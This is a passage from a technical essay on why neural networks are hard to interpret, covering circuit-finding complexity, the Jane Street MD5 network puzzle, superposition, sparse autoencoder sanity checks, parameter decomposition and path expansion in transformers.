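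Other questions are easy to answer. An analyst can find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on both sets and comparing the activations. An analyst can also find a circuit that preserves the output on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. The method is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful, because the method only guarantees that at least one neuron in the circuit is needed.

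| Question | Inputs covered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input satisfying P give an output satisfying Q? | all | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | one | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | all | Σp2-complete |
| Can deleting at most u neurons change the output? | one | NP-complete |
| Which sufficient circuit contains a neuron known to be needed? | one | tractable |
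| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not another? | given sets | tractable |

The first row is from Sälzer and Lange, and the rest are from Adolfi and colleagues. They note that the results also apply to neuron-by-neuron circuit searches in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs. They also discuss a well-known automated method that tests components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect on the output. This method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it works well for finding circuits with one neuron known to be needed.

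### How much a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, and theorists have used this to put a limit on what one forward pass can compute. The limit involves TC0, a class of problems that can be solved with a separate circuit of logic gates for each input length. Some gates are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth, the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay constant.

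*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can reproduce the forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. The basic reason is that each layer sums many numbers and applies simple functions to the results. Threshold gates can do this in a constant number of steps, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed depth.

The proof assumes limited precision, which *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines as activations of O(log n) bits for an input of length n. Doubling the input length therefore adds only a constant number of bits. Without a limit like this, a single number could store the whole input. The result also includes a uniformity condition, which requires that one procedure using very little memory can generate the circuit for any input length. This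 prevents someone from hiding answers in the circuits for particular lengths.

TC0 includes multiplication and sorting, but probably not tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles. A program can do this with a short loop that applies one shuffle at a time. Researchers believe that no constant-depth threshold circuits can do it for lists of every length, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do it for every length in a single forward pass, though one that writes out intermediate steps can avoid this limit. The theorem concerns growing inputs, so it doesn't rule out a particular model handling every list up to some maximum length.

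*The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to transformers' processing of all positions in parallel, which makes them fast to train. It suggests that any architecture parallel enough to train at very large scale will probably face similar restrictions.

Cryptography gives strong reason to think that functions computed in so few steps can still be hard to analyze. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no fast algorithm has a realistic chance of finding an input that produces that output. *Cryptography in NC0* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2006) shows that there are one-way functions in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, provided that one-way functions exist in NC1, a class of circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Most of the number-theoretic assumptions behind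 everyday cryptography imply that one-way functions do exist in NC1.

In this construction, each output bit depends on at most four input bits, so a 16-row table describes each output completely, and a reader could check the tables one by one. Considering the tables together is harder because each input bit can affect several outputs, so a choice that suits one table may conflict with another.

The construction uses extra random bits to split a long computation into short ones. As a simple case, take the XOR of four bits, x1 XOR x2 XOR x3 XOR x4, which depends on all four. Add three random bits r1, r2 and r3, and output these four values instead:

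```
x1 XOR r1
r1 XOR x2 XOR r2
r2 XOR x3 XOR r3
r3 XOR x4
```

Each output now depends on at most three bits. Every r appears twice, so XORing all four outputs cancels the random bits and gives the original answer. Apart from that answer, the outputs are random and reveal nothing about the x's. A method for inverting the new function would therefore also invert the original. The new function has more inputs and outputs, but no long chain of operations.

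Four input bits per output is close to the minimum. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2015), in *Minimizing Locality of One-Way Functions via Semi-Private Randomized Encodings*, report that a function cannot be one-way if each output depends on only two input bits. Inverting such a function means satisfying many conditions on pairs of bits, which a fast algorithm can do. Three bits are enough if a well-studied problem about decoding random error-correcting codes is hard.

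A ReLU network can compute functions like these with a single layer of neurons. For the table row where a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1, the neuron ReLU(a + (1 − b) + c + d − 3) outputs 1 on that row and 0 on all the others. Adding up the outputs of the neurons for the rows whose answer is 1 gives the output bit. If one-way functions of this kind exist, so do networks with one hidden layer that nobody can invert in practice, even if they know every weight.

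### A network that computes a hash

The trading firm Jane Street built a network with this kind of difficulty and published it as a puzzle, with all its weights. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved it. The network takes a short text and outputs one number. The firm supplied only one example input, "vegetable dog", which did not produce a positive output, and suggested starting with the last two layers.

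Alex saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, reports that the network has 2,721 layers and 55 inputs, one input per character of the text.

The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored targets. For a number v and a target t, three neurons compute

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

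With a target of 100, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 when v is 100, 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 when v is 101, and 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 when v is 102. When v is 99 or less, all three terms are zero. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if every number matches its target. Alex could read the targets from the stored constants, but he still had to find a text that produced them.

Alex first treated this as a search problem. He described the network with linear equations, plus one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron to record whether it was off. He gave these to a solver, which was in effect searching for an activation pattern, but it didn't finish. He then simplified the network. Most neurons in about 1,500 of the layers only copied a value forward, so he merged them with their neighbours. He also removed ReLUs whose input could never be negative and combined neurons with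 identical inputs. This reduced the network from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Next he calculated the range of values that each neuron could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he rewrote the problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values satisfying a logical formula. The formula had 200,000 variables. After a day the solver had reduced them to 20,000 and could get no further.

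After search failed, Alex considered what a puzzle designer would have built. He suspected a function meant to be hard to invert, such as a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. He also noticed that the layer widths followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that many common hash functions work in 32 blocks. He ran texts through the network and compared the values just before the final test with several well-known hashes of the same texts, which he computed separately. The values matched MD5, an old and widely used hash function.

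He now knew the algorithm and its target, but not the text. He also had no proof that the network computed MD5 on every input, and its output was wrong for texts longer than 32 characters. He spent two days on this fault, hoping it would let him reverse the hash. He got Gemini to write an ordinary implementation of MD5, recorded the values of each variable as it ran, and searched the network for neurons that took the same values. The matches let him trace the fault to the first seven layers, which encoded the length of the text incorrectly. He could then write a modified MD5 that made the same mistake, but it was still too hard to invert. When he told Jane Street about the fault, he learned that it was an accident.

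He eventually found the text by guessing. Small hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried pairs from a list of 10,000 common words without success, but a larger list contained the answer. According to the other solver, it was "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. That solver started with phrases from the essay and found the text on the first guess.

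Alex identified the algorithm in far more detail than researchers usually achieve for a language model. He knew what many individual neurons represented and could predict the network's errors, but he could not work out from this which input would trigger it. He had to search for the input, using only the name of the hash function and the 16 target values from the network. The search succeeded because the designers had chosen a text that was easy to guess. He could not have found a long random text this way. Someone who examines a network for a hidden trigger could likewise have a complete description of the test and no way to find an input that passes it.

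Identifying the algorithm also depended on MD5 being public. Alex could compare the network with a known program, first to recognize the algorithm and then to label the network's neurons.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These results may not apply to ordinary trained networks, because they concern networks that somebody designed to be difficult. The NP-completeness proofs encode logic puzzles in the weights, and Jane Street chose a hash function because search would fail on it. Ordinary networks aren't trained to be hard to analyze. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers regularly handle very large engineering formulas by using their structure. Experiments have also found few activation patterns in trained networks, which suggests that they are simpler than they could be.

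Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume an easier case. They also argue that experience so far fits their results, since existing methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another and produce circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. They accept that real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but think the available evidence is against it.

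That evidence is indirect. A fast, approximate method can fail on an easy problem, so its failures don't show that the problem is hard. Nobody has shown that finding circuits in an actual language model is as hard as the worst case, or that training produces anything like a one-way function.

Despite this objection, a network with no loops and few layers can still be hard to analyze. The hard examples have no loops, and some have only one layer. If trained networks are easier to analyze than these examples, the reason must be the weights that training produces, particularly how they arrange information across the thousands of numbers in each layer.

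## Width and superposition

An x86-64 processor, the kind in most laptops and servers, has 16 general-purpose registers, which hold the values a program is working on. Most instructions name two or three operands. For example, `add rax, rbx` reads two registers and changes one of them, so an analyst knows that the other general-purpose registers keep their values.

GPT-3's residual stream holds 12,288 numbers at each token position. Every neuron reads all of them and, unless its output is zero, changes all of them. An attention head's vectors are shorter, but they too are computed from all 12,288 numbers. A single operation in ordinary software typically uses a smaller share of the program's state, even when the total state is larger. A full input of 2,048 tokens gives GPT-3 about 25 million numbers, or 50 megabytes at two bytes each, and a web browser uses far more memory than that.

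This makes data flow much less informative. To find out why a program printed a wrong value, a programmer traces the value backwards through the assignments that produced it, which rules out most of the program's variables. In a transformer, the same trace rules out almost nothing, because a number near the end of the forward pass depends on almost every earlier number at its position and, through attention, on numbers at earlier positions too. Some of these dependencies matter and most probably don't, but the code doesn't show which.

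### What a perfect trace leaves out

Analysts can use transformers to test Olah's view that meaningful variables matter more than modular structure, because a transformer's control flow is already known. The DeMovfuscator had to recover a program's jumps, but someone analyzing GPT-3 starts with all 194 lines in order and can record every number they produce.

Suppose the record includes a neuron that computes

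ReLU(r1 + r2 − 1)

where r1 and r2 are two numbers in the residual stream. Let F be 1 if the text is in French and 0 if not, and let L be 1 if the text is about law and 0 if not. If r1 holds F and r2 holds L, the neuron outputs 1 for French legal texts and 0 for all others.

But earlier layers could store the same facts as r1 = (F + L)/2 and r2 = (F − L)/2. This loses no information, since r1 + r2 gives F and r1 − r2 gives L. The neuron now computes ReLU(F − 1), which is 0 for every text, although the same instruction detected French legal texts under the first encoding. Even an analyst who knew the control flow perfectly would therefore still need to know how the network encodes its facts.

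The architecture doesn't require the individual coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to a word embedding and undo it in the weights that read the embedding. This changes every coordinate but leaves the model's behaviour the same. Made of Bugs therefore treats the residual stream as an opaque object that a component can only query, by taking a dot product with some vector, or update, by adding a vector.

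Neurons are a more natural place to look for variables, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions operate on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information within a byte. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve facing left. This seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

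With the right variables, analysts could interpret each weight on its own, because it would connect two features with known meanings. Olah calls this the ultimate kind of modularity. But knowing the variables wouldn't answer every question. The student who solved Jane Street's puzzle had labelled many of the network's neurons and still couldn't calculate an input that triggered it.

### Three features in two dimensions

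The main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

```
A = ( 1.0,  0.00)
B = (-0.5,  0.87)
C = (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The network stores a set of active features by adding their vectors. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's vector. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

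| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The effect of one feature on another's reading is called interference. When only A is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so all three readings are correct. When A and B are both active, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no feature is active.

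The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.7 per cent of inputs, and the average squared error, summed over the three readings, is about 0.004. If the network instead gave A and B an axis each and always read C as 0, the error would be 0.05, about 13 times as high. But if each feature is active half the time, overlapping gives a larger error (0.56) than leaving C out (0.5). Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

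Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a list of features. When features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and ignored the rest. As features became sparser, the networks stored extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Networks without the final ReLU never stored extra features.

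In a pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature gives each neighbour a reading of 0.31. ReLU doesn't remove positive readings, so the networks also learned a small negative offset to reduce them, and longer feature vectors to compensate for the offset. Elhage and colleagues caution that such neat shapes may partly be peculiar to their toy model.

### How many directions fit

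A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. For example, a vector with D coordinates can have each one set to +1/√D or −1/√D by a coin flip. Every such vector has length 1. The dot product of two of them is a sum of D terms, each +1/D or −1/D, which mostly cancel. The result is typically about 1/√D in size, or 0.009 when D is 12,288.

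Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of this kind, says that the chance of a dot product larger than ε in either direction is at most 2·exp(−ε²D/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that there is room for at least

exp(ε²D/4)

vectors with every overlap no larger than ε. For ε = 0.1 and D = 12,288, this is about 2 × 10^13 vectors, and doubling D squares the number.

A network can't use all its features at once, because interference accumulates, and the number of active features matters much more than the total number. If z features are active, the noise in each reading is typically about √(z/D). With 100 active features and 12,288 dimensions, the noise is about 0.09. Even among a million inactive features, the largest false reading would be around 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 would usually separate active features from inactive ones. With 1,000 active features, the largest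 false readings would exceed 1, so the threshold would fail.

The width of the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to how many variables an analyst should expect. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they thought the full number was probably still orders of magnitude larger (Adler and Shavit, 2024, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*).

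### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as whether two features are both active. One neuron can detect this for one pair with ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), but covering every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how a network can detect whether both features in any pair are active, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs, if only a few features are active at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features. It counts how many are active, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is 0 unless at least two features in its subset are active. To find out whether A and B are both active, a later layer averages the neurons whose subsets contain both.

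Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If only A and B are active, all 20 output 1, so the average is 1. If only A and another feature C are active, the only neurons among the 20 that output 1 are those whose subsets also contain C. If there is one, the average is 0.05 when it should be 0. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair, and averaging keeps the error small.

If the m input features are themselves in superposition, the theorem by Hänni and colleagues requires a number of neurons that grows roughly as √m, although their abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3). Small errors could still grow exponentially over many layers, so their construction alternates the computing layers with error-correction layers, which reduce the interference. A network of width about m^(2/3) can then imitate a deep logic circuit with m values at each step.

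The proofs assume that features are either on or off, that only a few are on at any step, and that a dot product can read each one with a small error. They also describe what happens as m becomes very large, so they don't give exact sizes for real models. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use continuous features or features that are often active.

Another of their theorems shows that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains all these pairwise results. With the right dot product, an analyst can read "A and B" from an untrained network. Being able to read a property from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. The property may be like a value in a program's memory that no later instruction reads.

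Adler and Shavit prove a limit on how much a network can compute this way. In their version of the task, the network must give the result for each pair on a chosen list of m′ pairs. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a constant number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

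A network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features, although it can store exponentially many. This limit applies to any architecture, and a similar one holds for networks that sometimes make mistakes. The method of Hänni and colleagues doesn't violate the limit because their network computes every pair, so its weights don't need to record a particular choice of pairs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. It works for on/off features with a fixed maximum number active at once. Since it makes no errors on such inputs, its layers can feed into one another without error correction.

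Small trained networks can develop superposition without anyone designing it, but they don't always follow these constructions. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a network learned a dense solution to the pairwise task, in which every neuron helped to compute every output. *Computation in Superposition* describes networks that memorized athletes' names and could combine superposition with encodings that avoid it. A handcrafted version of one such encoding stored any number of name pairs with two neurons. An analyst who assumed superposition would misread the parts of a network that use such an encoding.

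### Packing many circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended these ideas from pairs of features to whole small networks. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on how many weights the large one has, not how many neurons. Their calculations underestimated how fast errors grow from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the construction to fix this and reached broadly the same conclusion.

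Their large network has D neurons per layer and contains many small circuits, each with d neurons per layer. Several large neurons carry copies of each small neuron, and each large neuron serves many circuits. If at most z circuits are active at once, the number that fits is roughly

D² / (z²d²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Without sharing, only D/d circuits would fit.

This result assumes that few circuits are active at once, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, that all neurons in an inactive circuit have the value 0, and that an inactive circuit doesn't respond to small amounts of noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq say that a more complicated construction could work without the uncorrelated weights and the exact zeros.

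The main source of error is leakage from active circuits into inactive ones. An inactive circuit's weights are still in the network, so the next layer can process the leaked signal and send some of it back to the active circuits as noise. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, so experiments with one computing layer miss them.

*Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of the construction with handwritten weights. Each small circuit had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers. A plain rotation breaks the noise assumption because it turns a small input into an equally small output, not into 0. The researchers therefore gave each circuit an indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not. Two neurons can clean up small errors in it:

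new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. The indicator does the same job as the `on` flag in a linearized program, but its value is spread over neurons that other circuits also use.

The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits if they shared no neurons. With one active circuit, the formula gives 62,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, the researchers already had difficulty fitting about 500 before noise disrupted the computation. They thought better error correction might keep the circuits stable for more layers, but that fitting many more circuits would be very hard. The formula describes very wide networks, so this test doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the formula can be a poor guide at moderate widths.

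Bushnaq doubts that current models come close to the theoretical maximum number of circuits. If he is right, analysts have far fewer to find. In early attempts to decompose models such as GPT-2 Small, he rarely found more separate pieces than there were neurons in a layer. This may be because related facts can share a circuit. For example, a model could use the same neurons to retrieve "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris", since both have the same answer.

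### Finding features in activations

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the model they are studying. It converts each activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are 0, and then uses z to reconstruct x:

```
z  = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x' = W_dec · z + b_dec
```

Here f is a function such as ReLU. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make x' close to x while keeping few entries of z active. Each column of W_dec is a direction that might be a feature.

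SAEs can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found the most common features and missed most of the others.

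When all features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another recovered 3 of the 3,200. The failures were therefore avoidable, but the reconstruction score didn't reveal them. The test was also demanding, because with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the noise in a simple dot-product reading is about 0.45, much higher than in the 12,288-dimensional example above.

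Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that kept some of their parts random. They used several SAE types on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and on Llama-3-8B from Meta. These were the headline scores:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
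| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but it could still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful feature perpendicular to the starting one. The results show that high scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own features, though they don't show that trained SAEs find nothing.

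*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used a more completely random comparison, a random projection with a similar number of active entries. The projection scored well below a standard SAE on all six benchmarks. But it still scored about 0.74 on two of them, so a reader who didn't know the projection was random could mistake it for a weak but useful SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another problem, that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

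SAEs can also divide features badly. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may fail to respond to "snake" because another feature responds to that word. Someone who relied on the label "begins with S" would make wrong predictions about when the feature is active.

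A transcoder is a similar tool that imitates an MLP by predicting its output from its input, using a wide layer with few active entries. This gives the analyst operations as well as variables, and researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace influences on a particular output. However, a transcoder works differently inside from the MLP it replaces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate explanations based on the transcoder to the model's actual weights, or to predict what the model will do on a different kind of text.

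These tools may also be less necessary than they seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the model's ordinary neurons to repeat a case study from transcoder research, and obtained similar results. Neurons tend to be harder to interpret than SAE features, but they are exact parts of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

### Decomposing the weights

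Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + u3·v3ᵀ + ...

Each piece of the matrix reads the input along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate operations on features in superposition. A correction term accounts for any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix.

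There are many ways to divide a matrix like this, so the method looks for pieces that the model can often do without. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains a function to estimate how much each piece matters for a given input, then reduces the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Training also pushes the estimates towards zero, so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

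Random reductions can miss a harmful combination. Suppose two pieces do the same job, so the model still works if one is removed but fails if both are. Among thousands of pieces, a random test might rarely reduce both strongly at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the combination of reductions that damages the output most, and train the decomposition to withstand it.

They applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. On any one input, a small fraction of the pieces was enough to account for the model's behaviour. Some pieces had understandable roles. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detected "it" followed by certain forms of "to be". They also used the decomposition to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicted emotions.

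Attention operations typically spanned several heads, so someone who studied one head at a time would usually have seen only part of an operation. This supports Olah's view that finding the right units matters more than the architecture's own divisions.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that their pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features, split less often, and gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts. They made these comparisons themselves, on a very small model. A single operation may also consist of several pieces in different layers, which an analyst has to group together. The researchers developed a grouping method but seldom used it, because most pieces were understandable alone.

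### Is there one correct list of features?

Not all information fits the description used so far, in which each feature is a single direction that is active to some degree. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so if an analyst treated each day as a separate feature, an input of Monday would produce a reading of 0.62 for Tuesday. Unlike the overlap in the three-feature example, which was an unwanted side effect, this overlap shows which days are close together, and a model could use it to work out what day comes three days after Friday.

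An SAE can cover a circle with several directions, one for each part of the circle. The reconstruction may be accurate, but the list of directions doesn't show that they belong together or what order they come in. An analyst would have to recognize the circle separately.

It is also unclear what should count as one feature. Olah objects to defining a feature as any function of the input, because a detector for "car or cat" would then be as much a feature as a detector for cars. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation can be divided into, but admits that this is vague. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and favour defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition is hard to apply because an analyst usually doesn't have the larger network. Bushnaq and colleagues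 note that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Two different lists of features could both be useful for describing the same network, just as two different lists of variables can describe the same program. One program may store a date as a year, a month and a day, while another stores the number of days since 1970. An analyst could describe either program's memory in either form and correctly predict what the program does. An analyst can test a list of features by changing one feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

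## Every component writes on every token

When a branching program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can rule out every instruction that did not execute in that run. In the four-block program linearized earlier, an input of 20 never reaches block 2, so a wrong answer for that input can't come from `y = x + 1`. If a program crashes on one file but not on another, the lines that ran only for the first file are a good place to look for the cause.

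Neither method works on a dense transformer, because every head and neuron runs on every token. In a linearized program, inactive blocks write to scratch copies, so they have no effect. A transformer has no scratch copies, and every component adds its output to the residual stream.

An attention head can't switch itself off. Its attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so its update always comes from a weighted average of value vectors. It comes closest to adding nothing when it attends to a position whose value vector is small. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) describes heads that use certain tokens, such as the first one in the text, as a resting position of this kind. A GELU neuron rarely outputs exactly zero either. Nearly every component therefore contributes something, and an analyst has to work out how much.

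### The output as a sum

For a component's direct effect on the output, this question has an exact answer. No layer overwrites the residual stream, so the final vector at a token position is

r = e + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

where e is the token's embedding. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads and 96 MLPs, so the sum has 9,313 terms. Splitting each MLP into neurons gives about 4.7 million.

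Leaving normalization aside, the model prefers token A to token B if d · r is positive, where d is again the difference between their scoring vectors. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

d · r = d · e + Σ d · (head output) + Σ d · (MLP output)

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the preference for A over B. An analyst can compute all of them from a single run and sort them by size.

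Normalization complicates this, because the model rescales r to a standard size before the final scoring step. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of layer normalization, the usual method, is a fixed linear operation that an analyst can merge into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be merged, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and so on every component.

Take a residual stream with only two numbers, let d be (1, 0), and suppose that normalization divides r by its length. Three components write to the stream:

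| Component | Output | Direct contribution after division |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Head 1 | (2, 0) | 0.4 |
| Head 2 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Total | (3, 4), length 5 | 0.6 |

Head 2 contributes nothing directly to the score, but deleting it leaves the vector (3, 0), whose length is 3, and raises the score from 0.6 to 1. Deleting head 1 instead leaves (1, 4), whose length is about 4.12, and lowers the score by 0.36 to 0.24, although head 1 contributed 0.4. Every component thus affects how much the others contribute to the score.

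Direct contributions also leave out anything a component does through later layers. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in a two-layer model without MLPs. Some of its second-layer heads, which they named induction heads, continue repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached "urs" for the second time. An induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

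The induction head can find that position only because a first-layer head has already recorded, at "ley", which token came before it. The first-layer head wrote this record at a different position from the one where the model makes its prediction, so the record does not appear in the sum for the final vector.

### Counting the routes

To include indirect effects, an analyst can expand each component's input in the same way as its output. This is simplest in a model without MLPs, with every head's attention weights held at the values they took on a particular text. Each head then becomes a linear operation. With one head per layer and two layers,

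r = (1 + h2)(1 + h1) e = e + h1 e + h2 e + h2 h1 e

The four terms are routes from input to output. Information can bypass both heads, pass through either one, or pass through both. With H heads in each of L layers, a route has H + 1 options at each layer, one for each head and one for skipping the layer. Twelve layers of 12 heads give 13^12 routes, or about 2.3 × 10^13. By the same formula, GPT-3's heads alone would give about 5 × 10^190.

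A transformer has a single control path, but each run uses all its data paths at once, whereas a run of a branching program takes only one of its possible paths. The number of data paths grows quickly because each layer adds its output to its input. In a layer with 12 attention heads, the line `r = r + attention(r)` multiplies the number of terms in the expanded formula by 13, one for each head and one for the unchanged input. The network never computes these terms separately, so anyone tracing where the output came from has to work them out.

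Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas derived this expansion in *Attention is not all you need* (2021) and counted the routes by length. In a model with L layers of H heads each, C(L, l) · H^l routes pass through exactly l heads. In the 12-layer example, about three quarters of the routes pass through 11 or 12 heads.

Most of these routes could be negligible individually but still matter together. Suppose the direct route from the embedding makes a contribution of size 1, and each head's output is 1 per cent as large as its input.

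| Heads on the route | Number of routes | Contribution of each | Total if all have the same sign | Typical total if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 380,160 | 0.000001 | 0.38 | 0.0006 |

An analyst who discarded every route contributing less than 0.001 would be nearly right if the signs were random. But if the signs all agreed, the discarded routes through two heads would add up to almost as much as the direct route. The individual sizes are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to measure the total.

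Dong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect long routes to matter less. A head averages over positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions more alike. They prove that a network made only of attention, with no way to skip a layer, loses the differences between positions extremely fast as layers are added, provided its weights are not too large.

They also trained three transformers with six layers and two or three heads per layer, then made predictions from random samples of routes of a given length. Predictions from routes through a single head were over 80 per cent accurate at memorizing labels, 60 per cent at sorting letters, and 65 per cent at identifying which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Predictions from long routes were little better than guessing. But these were very small models, and all the long routes together may be useful even if a sample of them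 is not.

Elhage and colleagues measured the total effect of each route length without listing any routes:

1. Run the model and save every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights fixed, save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct route reaches the output.
3. Run it again and add the outputs saved in step 2. This allows routes through one head.
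4. Repeat with the newly saved outputs to allow routes through two heads, and so on.

The improvement in prediction from one run to the next shows how much the longer routes add. In the two-layer model, routes through two heads added little. But the procedure holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't measure how one head affects where another attends, and the first-layer head helps the induction heads by affecting where they attend.

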